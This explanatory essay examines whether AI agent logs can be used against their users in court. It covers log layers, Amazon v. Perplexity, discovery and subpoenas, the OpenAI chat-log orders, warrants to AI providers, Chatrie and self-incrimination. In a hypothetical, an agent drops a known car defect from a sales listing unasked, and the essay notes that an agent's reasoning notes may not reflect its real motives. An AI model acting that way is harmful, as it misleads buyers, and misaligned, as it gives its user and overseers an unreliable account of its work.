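# Should AI agents keep logs that can be used against their own users?

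## What an AI agent records, and why the record can hurt its user

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks for a person by taking actions, such as sending messages or making purchases. The person who instructs it is the user, and the company that runs it is the provider. While the agent works, its software stores a record, called the agent log, of what the user asked for, what the agent did and what happened as a result. People can use the log to work out why an agent booked the wrong flight or paid the wrong person, but it can also be used in court as evidence against the user.

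Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said on 21 October 2026 that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts with Meta's agent, Muse, in a month and a half (CNA, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, October 2026). On 2 December, OpenAI gave $20-a-month subscribers access to its own personal agents, which can send email and buy things through any accounts the user connects (Fortune, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...*, December 2026).

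Cheong, Hua and colleagues argue in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that agents differ from earlier software in how much people delegate to them. A spreadsheet recalculates when someone changes a formula, while an agent takes a goal and chooses how to reach it. In their example, a user wants an agent to book a flight home in time for a daughter's recital and to move a dentist's appointment if there is a clash. The agent needs information about the recital and the dentist, access to the user's calendar and a way to pay, and all of these details can end up in the log.

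Overseers, such as regulators, outside auditors and the provider's own safety staff, want detailed logs because an agent that chooses how to carry out a task can choose a bad method. But a more detailed log also reveals more about the user.

### The layers of an agent log

In a hypothetical case, a user asks an agent to sell a used car and mentions that the gearbox slips. The agent writes a listing that does not mention the gearbox, posts it on a marketplace site, answers questions and agrees a price. The buyer drives the car for two weeks, finds the fault and sues, claiming that the seller hid it.

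The log of that sale would have roughly five layers. Products differ, so the last column gives only the usual arrangement.

| Layer | What it holds | In the car sale | Where it usually sits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions | The user's own words, with any files or earlier messages the agent draws on | The request to sell, and the remark about the gearbox | The user's account, with a copy on the provider's servers |
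| Reasoning text | Working notes that the model writes before it acts | A line on what to put in the listing | The provider's servers; the app may show the user a summary |
| Tool calls and results | Each request the agent sends to another program, and the reply | The listing as posted, the messages to the buyer, the site's confirmations | The provider's servers, or part there and part on the user's device |
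| Approvals | Who agreed to which step, and when | The user's tap on "post" | The user's account and the provider's servers |
| Metadata | Times, account and device identifiers, model version, errors | The minute the listing went up | The provider's servers |

A tool here is any outside program that the agent can operate, such as a browser, an email account or a payment service. Tool calls are the only part of the record that an ordinary chatbot conversation lacks, and they are often the largest part.

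The reasoning text needs more caution than the rest. Cheong and colleagues argue that AI agents lack the introspective access needed to give an honest account of their own reasons, so the text may not reflect the agent's actual motives, even though it reads like a record of them. It can also contain statements about the user that the user never made. If the notes in the car sale include the line "the seller would probably prefer not to mention this", a jury could easily mistake the model's guess for a report of what the seller wanted.

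How much of this survives depends on settings that engineers chose long before any dispute. ComplexDiscovery's *When the agent becomes a witness*, a set of exercises for people who deal with electronic evidence, describes these choices in a model essay. A log may record only the fact that a tool was called, or also the call's details and result. It may cover every request or one in 100. It may keep the user's prompt or only a hash, a short code computed from the text that can't easily be turned back into words. It may give the version of the model that answered, or just the name of the service. An agent might retrieve 400 passages, discard 380, call three tools and retry one, and the log might show almost none of this. If the log records an approval with only a name and a time, it shows that somebody approved the listing, but not whether they read it.

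The essay goes on to claim that an agent's log is the first draft of its operator's defence. In the mock cross-examination that follows, the tutor rejects the accusation about motive but keeps the smaller point that somebody designed the log and a court may need to examine the design. That point seems right, and it matters to users as well as lawyers. Engineers mostly build logs to fix faults and control costs. An audit trail is a more demanding kind of log, built so that someone else can later reconstruct and check what was done, by whom and on whose authority. A user who needs the log to prove innocence needs an audit trail, but the provider may have kept only enough to debug the software.

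Where an agent runs determines who holds the evidence. According to HaystackID, a company that handles electronic evidence for lawyers, a cloud agent runs on the provider's machines and may produce and keep its whole log there, on the provider's schedule, while an agent inside the user's own browser splits the log between the user's device and the provider's servers. Comet, a browser made by the AI start-up Perplexity, is of the second kind. Perplexity has said that a user's login details stay on the user's device and never reach its servers (quoted in Digital Commerce 360, 2025). But when the user wants an item from a shop, the browser may send Perplexity an encrypted screenshot or a snapshot of the page's code, and Perplexity's servers send back instructions, according to PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back*. A screenshot of a logged-in shopping page could well include a name, an address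 and past orders.

In a letter demanding that Perplexity keep its agent out of the Amazon store, Amazon (2025) alleged that Perplexity's terms gave it broad rights to collect passwords, payment methods and shopping histories. This is an opponent's reading of the terms, and it doesn't show what Perplexity's servers actually hold. Amazon has since made a similar complaint about Muse, saying it appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta responds that Muse can use what a person puts in secure storage without seeing it, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). Users can't easily settle either dispute, because they normally have only the part of the record that the app lets them open and export.

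### How an agent log differs from a chat log

A chat log is the stored text of a conversation with a chatbot, and it doesn't record actions taken for the user. If the car's owner had asked a chatbot whether sellers must disclose a slipping gearbox, the chat log would show that the owner knew of the fault. That could hurt the owner, but people ask about many things they never do, and the buyer's lawyer would still need other evidence to connect the question to the listing.

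An agent log records the remark about the gearbox, the draft, the approval and the finished listing in order, with times, so it already links what a person said they wanted to what the agent then did in that person's name. Those acts also affect other people. Cheong and colleagues point out that agents send emails and sign up for services in ways that create commitments and lead others to rely on them. Here the buyer relied on the agent's work and now has a reason to look for the log.

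Whether the log hurts the seller depends on a few words. Suppose the seller mentioned the gearbox and then typed "leave that out". The buyer then has proof, in the seller's own words from minutes before the listing went up, that the seller knew about the defect and chose to hide it.

Suppose instead that the seller never told the agent to leave out the gearbox. The agent mentioned it in the first draft but dropped it from a later one while shortening the text to fit the site's word limit. The same kind of record would then show that the seller didn't order the omission. Without it, the seller could only insist "I told the agent about it", which a dishonest seller would also say.

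The second log only partly protects the user. It still proves that the user knew about the gearbox, which the buyer might otherwise have struggled to show. If the user tapped "post" on the final version, the buyer will argue that the user saw the omission and accepted it, and a log without reading times cannot settle that. Even if the agent was at fault, the user might still have to pay. Under American agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, the person who delegates generally bears the consequences of the agent's mistakes within the task, as Cheong and colleagues explain. They also stress that AI agents are not legal agents in this sense in most current settings, so it is uncertain how far the rule would apply to the car sale.

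### Amazon v. Perplexity

Before a court can use an agent's log against someone, it has to decide whose conduct the log records. In August 2026, in a dispute about shopping, a federal appeals court partly answered that question.

Perplexity's Comet browser runs on the user's own computer. Its optional agent, the Assistant, can shop on Amazon.com when the user tells it to. Amazon had told Perplexity before the launch that its AI products were not welcome in the store. A browser identifies itself to websites with a line of text called a user-agent string. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026), Perplexity declined to use one that would have let Amazon spot the Assistant and block it. Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law.

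On 9 March 2026 the trial judge, Maxine Chesney, granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case is running. It barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems and required Perplexity to destroy every copy of the Amazon data that the agents' visits had produced, including customers' data, as HaystackID notes. If that requirement had stood, much of the record of what users' agents did on Amazon might have been destroyed.

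On 4 August, three judges of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, cancelled the injunction. The Act punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorisation, and the judges read "whoever" to mean a person. The Assistant, they wrote, "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*), so the question was whether the user or Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers. The Supreme Court had already read "access" to mean entering a computer system or part of one, so the judges looked at the traffic, which *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) describes. The user's browser fetches pages from Amazon, and the Assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and gets navigation instructions back. Perplexity's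 servers never contact Amazon's directly. The judges concluded that receiving screenshots and sending instructions did not, by itself, amount to entering Amazon's computers, and that the user was the one who had entered them.

Amazon had argued that the Assistant behaved like an efficient human shopper taking orders from Perplexity's servers, which would have made the access Perplexity's. The argument was plausible. According to a news report carried by Stockopedia, Judge Eric Tung suggested at the June hearing that the user might be handing Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then used to go in, and said that much of the case "turns on the proper analogy".

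Courts read an ambiguous criminal law in favour of the accused, and the judges also worried that if Perplexity had broken this one, its users might be guilty of helping, as SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) recounts. The ruling spares users from being Perplexity's accomplices, but it does so by treating them as the ones who did the accessing. According to the headline of Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit*, users might violate hacking law themselves, though an AI agent can't.

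The decision was preliminary and narrow. The judges assessed who was likely to win, on an early record, and did not decide anyone's final liability. "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," they wrote. They dealt only with "access" under the two hacking laws and left open whether Perplexity might be liable in tort, the branch of law covering civil wrongs such as negligence and fraud. The product's design also mattered a great deal. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) warns that courts may treat agents differently when they do not work through the user's own computer.

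On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, FindLaw reported. On 10 September, the court rejected Amazon's latest bid and left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted, Constantin writes. The ruling relied on an account of what those servers did and did not do, so if Amazon can prove a relevant falsehood, it could reopen the question of who did the accessing.

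Amazon has meanwhile turned from hacking law to contract law. The Ninth Circuit had said in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service with its users. On 20 September Amazon began blocking Muse, and a popup told shoppers that an unauthorised agent violates its Conditions of Use, "to which our customers have agreed". That contract binds the shopper, and Eric Goldman, a law professor who added comments to McCarthy's article, had already asked whether the ruling leaves Perplexity's users open to claims from Amazon.

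If the user is the one who acts, a case about the act needs proof of what the user intended and authorised. HaystackID expects disputes over permission to proceed user by user, each depending on what that user told the agent to do and what the agent then did. The agent's log is the obvious place to look for both. HaystackID sells evidence services, so it has an interest in this forecast, and up to September Amazon had acted against companies, not shoppers. There may never be many such cases, but even a single lawsuit over one car would need the same proof.

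### The buyer's lawsuit

The used-car case is about fraud and contract, not hacking, so *Amazon v. Perplexity* would not decide it. But a court that treats the agent as a tool will probably ask what the person using it knew and intended, and the buyer will want the log as evidence.

The buyer would start with discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand relevant documents and data from the other. Discovery covers what the seller holds, including whatever the seller can export from the app. For the layers the provider holds, the buyer might need a subpoena, a legal demand for testimony or records that can go to people outside the lawsuit. If the police suspected a crime, they could ask a judge for a warrant to search for or seize specified things. To get one, they must show probable cause, roughly a good reason to believe that they will find evidence of an offence.

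The seller might try to keep the log out of evidence by claiming privilege, a rule that excludes certain confidential communications, such as what a client tells a lawyer, even when they are relevant. Or the provider might already have deleted the log at the end of its retention period, the set time it keeps a record. Deletion would help a seller who typed "leave that out", but it would hurt one who needed the log to show that the agent left out the gearbox unasked.

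A use restriction lets people keep and read a record for one purpose, such as safety, but not use it for another, such as proving fault. Under such a rule, the provider's safety staff could study the log of the car sale, discover that their agent tends to leave defects out of listings, and fix the problem, but the buyer could not show the same log to a jury.

The disagreement about logs is partly about what the agent owes the person it works for. A human broker who sold the car would owe the seller confidentiality and loyalty, which means putting the seller's interests first within the task. The broker could still become a witness, but would not usually have kept a timed, word-for-word copy of everything the seller said. Cheong and colleagues doubt that today's AI agents can carry out such duties, because the provider and other parties shape what the agent does. Others think the duties should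 shape how providers build agents, including their logs.

One position is that agents should keep full logs, and that the ordinary rules of discovery, subpoenas, warrants and privilege should decide who can see them. Another is that an agent owes its user loyalty and should therefore record less about the user. A third is that agents should keep full logs so that overseers can check the agent, but with restrictions on using those logs against the user in court.

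## How courts, opponents and police obtain the records

Courts are now applying the rules that legislators and judges made for obtaining private records such as letters, emails and telephone bills to what people type into AI systems. The main cases so far are about chat logs, but agent logs are often stored on the same servers, and the same rules would apply to them. How easily someone can get a log depends on who they are and who has a copy.

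| Who wants the log | Where they look | Usual tool | Main obstacles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An opponent in a lawsuit | The user | A document request under Rule 34 | Relevance, cost, privilege |
| An opponent in a lawsuit | The provider | A subpoena under Rule 45 | The Stored Communications Act |
| Police | The user's phone or computer | Consent or a warrant | Probable cause, and the passcode |
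| Police | The provider | A warrant | Probable cause, and a specific description of the data |

The rule numbers come from the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which govern lawsuits in federal courts. A dispute over one used car would normally go to a state court, but many states have similar rules. Small-claims courts usually allow little or no discovery, so if the car was cheap enough, the buyer might never get to request the log.

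### Asking the user

Rule 34 lets the buyer send the seller a written request for documents and data in the seller's "possession, custody, or control". The seller usually has 30 days to hand them over or object, and the buyer can then ask a judge to order the seller to produce them. The request must be relevant to the dispute and in proportion to what is at stake.

Those limits can defeat a request for AI records. In September 2025, a federal court in New York refused to make The New York Times hand over prompts and outputs from its internal AI tool (Arnold & Porter, *Courts Are Starting To Define What "AI Discovery" Means*, 2025). The court found that the records were irrelevant to the newspaper's copyright claims against OpenAI and that, in any case, checking tens of thousands of entries for privileged material would cost too much. The car seller could hardly make either objection, because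 the log is short and deals directly with the point in dispute.

It is less clear how much of the log the seller controls, since the provider usually holds most of it. Federal courts use three tests of control, according to HaystackID, citing the Sedona Conference, a non-profit legal policy group. Some courts ask whether the person has a legal right to get the record on demand. Others ask the same thing but add a duty to tell the opponent about relevant records that outsiders hold. The rest ask only whether the person could get the record in practice, even without a right to it. The Sedona Conference prefers the legal-right test but warns that courts apply all three inconsistently, even within one region.

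Under any of these tests, the seller probably controls whatever the app will export. The seller's control over the provider's internal records of each tool call is less certain. A court that looks at practical ability might tell the seller to ask the provider for them, while a court that requires a legal right might not. Privacy laws could provide that right. Californians, for example, can ask many companies for a copy of their personal information, so an opponent could argue that a Californian seller has a legal right to far more of the log than the app displays.

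### Going to the provider

If the seller's copy is incomplete, the buyer can try to get the records from the provider with a subpoena under Rule 45. The seller or the provider can ask a judge to quash, or cancel, the subpoena. A New York state judge did this for an OpenAI user, ruling that the ChatGPT records were legal research for a lawsuit, according to The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* (2026).

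Most users would rely on a broader objection under the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which bars companies that carry or store people's messages from revealing the contents, with listed exceptions. The exceptions include warrants but not civil lawsuits. In *Crispin v. Christian Audigier* (2010), a federal court in California therefore held that Facebook and MySpace could not hand over users' private messages in response to a civil subpoena. Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* (2026) predicts that courts will treat AI providers the same way, though it notes that no reported decision has settled whether a one-to-one conversation with a chatbot is a "communication" under the Act.

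There is a good argument that a user's exchanges with an AI model are electronic communications. Riana Pfefferkorn, in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, points out that a web browser also exchanges messages with a machine, and courts have readily called those exchanges electronic communications for more than 20 years. Courts have also treated the words people type into search engines as contents of communications. On this view, the Act protects both the user's prompt and the model's reply.

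The provider's own use of the data could weaken that protection. One part of the Act covers companies that store or process data for the public, but only if they have no authority to look at the contents for other purposes. ChatGPT has a setting that controls whether OpenAI may use a person's chats to improve its models. An opponent could argue that a user who leaves it on has given the provider that authority and so lost this part of the protection. The provider could answer that the part of the Act covering companies that transmit messages still applies.

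The ban also covers only contents. HaystackID notes that metadata, security logs and some records of an agent's actions need separate analysis. In the car sale, the remark about the gearbox is clearly contents. The time the listing went up probably isn't, so the provider could disclose it. The agent's messages to the buyer are contents too, but the buyer already has them.

Even where the Act applies, it gives the seller little protection, because consent lifts the ban and a court can order a party to consent. In *Flagg v. City of Detroit* (2008), a pager company stored the city's text messages. The judge agreed that the company could not answer a civil subpoena, but found that the city controlled the messages because its contract with the company let it request them. He ordered the city to authorise their release. In *Al Noaimi v. Zaid* (2012), a federal court in Kansas made a man consent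 to the release of his stored emails. *Colorado Lawyer* therefore advises lawyers to send their requests to the opposing party rather than to the AI company. The Act mostly determines who has to hand over the log, and it gives the user a chance to object first.

### Keeping and destroying evidence

All of this assumes the log still exists. In American civil cases, the duty to preserve evidence begins when a person reasonably expects a lawsuit, which may be well before anyone files one. The car seller's duty would probably begin when the buyer complained about the gearbox and threatened to sue. From then on, the seller should not delete the conversation with the agent and may have to switch off any automatic deletion.

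Rule 37(e) sets the penalties for losing electronic evidence. It applies when one side failed to take reasonable steps to keep the evidence and nobody can replace it from another source. If the loss harms the other side, the judge can order measures to repair the harm, such as letting the buyer tell the jury that the log is missing. Harsher penalties require proof that the side that lost the evidence meant to deprive the other of it. The judge can then tell jurors to presume that the log would have hurt the seller, or can decide the case for the buyer. Destroying a record to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

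A seller who typed "leave that out" would therefore take a large risk by deleting the log after the complaint, but could usually delete it the day after the sale, when no dispute was expected, without breaking any rule. A short retention period would delete it automatically.

A seller whose agent dropped the gearbox unasked may struggle to save the log, because a user's duty to preserve evidence does not stop the provider's deletion schedule, as HaystackID explains. The seller can ask the provider in writing to keep the log, but the letter doesn't bind a company outside the lawsuit, so compelling it generally takes a subpoena or a court order. Police can compel a provider to keep existing records with only a written request, which under the Stored Communications Act lasts 90 days while investigators get a warrant and can be renewed for another 90.

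There may be little time to obtain a conversation after a user deletes it. When a consumer deletes a ChatGPT conversation, OpenAI removes it from the account at once and from its systems within 30 days, unless it has a legal or security reason to keep it, according to the company's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). In 2025, a court ordered OpenAI to keep deleted conversations for a large share of its users.

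### The New York Times and 20 million chats

The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement in federal court in Manhattan. According to OpenAI, they wanted ChatGPT's logs partly to find people using the chatbot to get around their paywalls. The people who wrote the chats were not parties to the case.

On 13 May 2025, Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who handles discovery disputes in the case, ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate" output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order included chats that users had chosen to delete and sessions they had marked as temporary. It covered ChatGPT's free and ordinary paid plans and most business customers who connect their own software to OpenAI's models. It did not cover the Enterprise and Edu versions, which OpenAI sells to large organisations and universities, or customers with a "zero data retention"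 agreement, whose prompts and answers OpenAI never stores.

OpenAI objected that the order would make it break its privacy promises. On 26 June, the trial judge, Sidney Stein, refused to overturn it. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), Stein thought it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete their chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright. Some users may well have that motive, but people also delete chats about illness, money and marriages, and they had no lawyer in court to make that point.

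The parties later agreed to end the order. The Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), filed on 9 October, released OpenAI from the general duty to keep new logs as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except for data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep saving logs from accounts linked to several dozen websites that the publishers had named. OpenAI describes the remaining data as limited, dating from April to September 2025, and accessible only to a small, audited legal and security team.

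By then the publishers were also asking to read the logs. OpenAI says the Times first demanded 1.4 billion conversations. The dispute narrowed to a sample of 20 million, from which OpenAI would remove identifying details. OpenAI offered to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that Wang rejected that plan and ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million. Conversations that didn't involve the publishers' work could still matter to OpenAI's defence of fair use, the rule that allows some copying without permission.

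On 5 January 2026, Judge Stein upheld Wang's decision, writing that she had "adequately balanced ChatGPT users' privacy interests" against the relevance of the logs (quoted in MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets*, 2026). Wang had relied on three safeguards, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026): the sample was a tiny part of the tens of billions of logs OpenAI held, OpenAI would de-identify it, and a protective order limited what the publishers could do with it. Stein also found that the law did not require Wang to choose the least burdensome form of discovery. According to The AI Report's *Federal Judge Orders OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*, he reasoned that users had submitted their chats voluntarily and that nobody disputed OpenAI's ownership of the logs.

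OpenAI complied. Its *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* describes access controls meant to stop the Times from copying or printing material that isn't directly relevant to the case. *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs* (Belanger, 2026) reports that the publishers asked for sanctions against OpenAI and for what could be millions of deleted chats.

The judges took privacy into account, and their safeguards offer real protection. A publisher's lawyer reading a de-identified chat about a gearbox would have no easy way to find the car. But the safeguards would work less well on agent logs, because dates, places and errands can identify a family even after the names are removed, as in Cheong and colleagues' example of the recital and the dentist's appointment. The preservation order is the more worrying precedent for users. It suspended deletion, in a lawsuit between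 two companies, for people who had done nothing to attract a court's attention, and only data that OpenAI had never stored was certain to stay out of reach.

### Police searches and the first AI warrants

Police can get the records by searching the user's phone. If the user agrees to the search, officers need no warrant, and they don't have to explain that the user may refuse. Consent has limits, however, and someone who unlocks a phone to show an officer a car listing has not obviously agreed to a search through months of instructions to an agent. Without consent, police normally need a warrant, even to search a phone they have taken from someone they have just arrested. The Supreme Court decided this in *Riley v. California* (2014) because phones hold so much personal information.

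Police can avoid the phone altogether by serving a warrant on the provider. The user may not hear of it for some time, since the Stored Communications Act lets the government obtain contents by warrant without telling the customer. In the autumn of 2025, a court in Maine unsealed the first known federal warrant to OpenAI. Homeland Security Investigations agents looking into activity on the dark web didn't know who their suspect was, but they knew of a particular prompt and ChatGPT's reply, and they asked OpenAI for the account behind it. OpenAI tells police that its answers to warrants can include text and files that users put in or got back, according to a post from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2025).

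Pfefferkorn reads the warrant as a sign that the federal government accepts that the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots, because the agent's sworn statement cited the Act. But she admits that the agent may have copied the wording from a standard form for email warrants. A second case, in which the FBI used a warrant to get a known suspect's prompts to xAI's chatbot Grok, is better evidence of the government's practice. OpenAI's policy is to release users' content only in response to a warrant or its equivalent, while xAI's looser policy also mentions subpoenas and court orders.

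*United States v. Kim* tested whether a defendant could stop such a warrant. Federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged Richard Kim, the former chief executive of a company called Zero Edge, with misleading investors and taking their money. On 15 June 2026, his lawyers asked Judge Lorna Schofield to quash the government's demand to OpenAI. They argued that it was too broad, that its dates were wrong and that the results would expose what he and his lawyers had said to each other. Schofield told OpenAI not to respond until she had ruled, according to Lee (2026), in *Former Goldman Sachs Casino Fraudster Moves to Quash OpenAI Subpoena Citing Privilege*. (The headline calls the demand a subpoena, but the judge's order calls it a warrant.)

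Later that month, she refused to quash the warrant. According to Suarez and Mieczkowski's *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment* (2026), she did not decide whether the search would sweep in privileged material, and she left Kim free to claim privilege over particular items later. Prosecutors had argued that a chatbot is not a lawyer, a view another Manhattan judge had taken in *United States v. Heppner* that February. Kim's case suggests that privilege will rarely stop a provider from handing over records, though it may still keep some of them out of the trial. Kim at least knew about the warrant in time to fight it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, wants AI companies to promise to notify users before complying with such demands, so that more people have the chance to challenge them.

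The Maine warrant asked for one account, but a company that can find one account from a prompt could presumably list every account that entered the same words. Lawyers call a demand for such a list a reverse warrant, because police start with the data and look for a suspect in it. Google has already faced reverse warrants for searches. In 2023, the Justice Department demanded the identities of hundreds of people who had looked up the Democratic and Republican party headquarters before someone planted pipe bombs there on the eve of the Capitol riot. Google fought the demand in secret as "grossly overbroad", according to Bloomberg Government's *Google's Secret Warrant Fight Over DOJ Pipe Bomb Probe Revealed* (2026). For agents, the equivalent would be a demand to identify everyone whose agent bought a certain chemical or wrote to a certain address.

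### Chatrie v. United States

Eleven days after that report, the Supreme Court decided a case about another kind of reverse warrant. In May 2019, a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia. The police had no suspect, so they obtained a geofence warrant, which required Google to look for every phone within 150 metres of the building around the time of the robbery. Google first supplied anonymous data covering one hour. It then gave the police two hours of movements for a smaller group of phones, and finally three names, including Okello Chatrie's.

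The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches, and police generally need a warrant to search for evidence of a crime. The government argued that it had not searched anything of Chatrie's, because he had let Google collect his location. It relied on the third-party doctrine, which dates from two 1970s cases about bank records and dialled telephone numbers. The doctrine holds that people who voluntarily give information to a company take the risk that the company will pass it to the police.

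On 29 June 2026, in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States*, six of the nine justices ruled that the police had carried out a search. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for five of them. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court had already refused to apply the third-party doctrine to a week of location records from mobile phone masts, and Kagan found Google's records even more revealing. She also rejected the idea that Chatrie had given up his privacy by switching the feature on. She reasoned that nearly everything people do on a smartphone requires a similar choice, and that they don't forfeit protection "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do". It made no difference that the police had looked at only two hours of data.

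In a passage that could matter a great deal for AI records, Kagan compared the location data to a personal journal that the user can consult and edit. She grouped the data with emails, documents, photographs and calendars, which users reasonably regard as their own even when Google stores them. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result but not the reasoning, reached a similar conclusion through property law. He reasoned that the data belonged to Chatrie because Chatrie could review, edit, export and delete it, and because Google had promised to keep others out.

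The Court did not decide whether the warrant was valid. The warrant had let officers choose which phones to follow with little guidance from a judge, and the justices left the appeals court to decide whether it was specific enough and whether the police had probable cause at each step. UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) predicts that the ruling will not help Chatrie. Courts generally admit evidence that police gathered in good faith under a warrant, even if the warrant is later found defective.

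The Court also didn't mention AI. Suarez and Mieczkowski warn lawyers that a chat log isn't location data, so *Chatrie* can't establish by itself that the Fourth Amendment protects it. They would combine it with *United States v. Warshak* (2010), in which a federal appeals court held that people keep a reasonable expectation of privacy in emails stored by a commercial provider, and that the government needs a warrant to get them. A prompt, like an email, is something a person writes and entrusts to a company. Lawyers could cite *Warshak* to show that the user has a privacy interest in the prompt, and *Chatrie* to rebut the claim that the user gave up that interest by sharing it. EFF also expects *Chatrie* to have broad implications for data from other apps.

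Courts could still decline to take that step. Pfefferkorn notes that many lower courts read *Carpenter* narrowly when they considered other kinds of surveillance. Justice Samuel Alito, who dissented, thought that a person's Amazon purchases, Google searches and Venmo payments still fell squarely within the third-party doctrine, though he feared that the majority's logic would eventually reach them. The law firm WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* treats his examples as a guide to where the reasoning might lead, not as current law. The firm expects protection to be stronger the more users treat the material as their own and the more it reveals about them.

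An agent log contains records on both sides of Alito's line. The user's instructions are like emails, and probably have the best claim to protection of anything in the log. The record of what the agent bought is like a purchase history, and the shop and the bank also have copies of it. Police may therefore never need the log to find out whether an agent paid for something, but they will want it to learn what the user was trying to do.

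The Fourth Amendment matters even though the Stored Communications Act and the companies' own policies already point to a warrant, mainly because contents can be excluded from a trial if police violate the Amendment by not getting one. Defendants can't have contents excluded merely because police broke the Act, which Congress can also amend. But the Fourth Amendment restrains only the government, so it gives the car seller no defence against the buyer's document request. Judge Stein's remark that ChatGPT users had shared their chats voluntarily also came in a civil case, where *Chatrie* does not apply.

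### Why the right to silence rarely helps

The Fifth Amendment protects people from being forced to be witnesses against themselves in a criminal case, but under *Fisher v. United States* (1976) it usually doesn't cover a record of their own words. In that case, tax investigators wanted papers that accountants had prepared for taxpayers, who had then passed them to their lawyers. The Supreme Court held that the amendment protects people from being made to testify, and that nobody had forced anyone to write the papers. The government could therefore obtain them, however damaging their contents.

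The seller typed "leave that out" voluntarily. If prosecutors get the log from the provider, they don't compel the seller to do anything, so the Fifth Amendment's protection against compelled self-incrimination doesn't apply.

*Fisher* left some protection for the act of handing records over. By producing a document, a person may admit that it exists, that they have it and that it is genuine. If the government already knows those things, the admission is a "foregone conclusion" that tells it nothing new, and a court can order the person to hand the document over. If the government doesn't know what records the person has, the protection can be strong. In *United States v. Hubbell* (2000), prosecutors made a man search his own files and hand over 13,120 pages, though they had almost no idea beforehand what he had. The Supreme Court did not let them use those documents to build a case against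 him.

Courts disagree about whether a suspect can be forced to unlock a phone. Entering a passcode looks like testimony, because the suspect has to use the contents of their own mind. Prosecutors reply that if police already know the suspect can open the phone, its unlocking is a "foregone conclusion" and police learn nothing new when the suspect enters the code. The highest courts of Massachusetts (2019) and New Jersey (2020) accepted that argument and allowed judges to compel suspects to unlock their devices. Pennsylvania's highest court (2019) rejected it, holding that the foregone-conclusion argument does not extend to passwords. Indiana's highest court (2020) ruled for the suspect because the state could not show that it already knew which files were on her phone.

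Federal courts also disagree about whether making someone unlock a phone with a fingerprint compels testimony. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit ruled that officers had not compelled testimony when they pressed a parolee's thumb to his phone. In 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, ruled that agents had done so when they ordered a man to unlock a phone with his thumb, because the act showed that he controlled the phone and knew how to open it.

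Where a log is stored can therefore change a user's rights as well as the odds that others obtain it. A user whose log exists only on an encrypted phone has an argument under the Fifth Amendment, at least in some states, but has none if the log is on a provider's server. Google moved its location histories from its own servers to users' devices in July 2025, and it says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for that data. Such warrants had grown from 982 in 2018 to more than 11,000 in 2020.

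### Britain and the European Union

In England and Wales, a party to an ordinary civil claim usually has to disclose documents that damage its own case, along with those that support it. This duty doesn't cover small claims, which would include many used-car disputes. Germany has no general discovery stage. A German judge can order someone to produce a document only if a party has already referred to it, so the buyer could not simply demand everything the agent had recorded.

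British police can get permission under the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 to order a suspect to unlock a device or hand over the key. Refusing is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison, or five in cases involving national security or child indecency. An EU regulation on electronic evidence, which applies from 18 August 2026, lets authorities in one member state demand data directly from a service provider in another, which normally has ten days to comply. To demand the contents of messages, authorities need a judge's approval, and the suspected offence must generally carry a maximum sentence of at least three years. Fraud in Germany carries up to five years, so authorities could in principle use such an order against a German seller who hid a slipping gearbox.

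## The case for full logs that courts can order produced

The buyer in the used-car case has several ways to demand the agent's log, but they all depend on someone having kept it. Supporters of full logs want providers to keep one every time. Judges would then decide who sees it, under the rules that already cover emails and bank statements. In its strongest form, the argument has four premises:

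1. An AI agent takes so many steps, so quickly, that nobody can reconstruct its work afterwards without a record.
2. Without a record, nobody can divide the blame between the user, the provider and the companies whose tools the agent used.
3. The people an agent harms did not choose to use it, and they need proof to get compensation.
4. Courts can already prevent abuse by limiting which records people must hand over and what the recipients may do with them.

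If all four are true, a provider that records less leaves injured people without evidence, and often honest users too.

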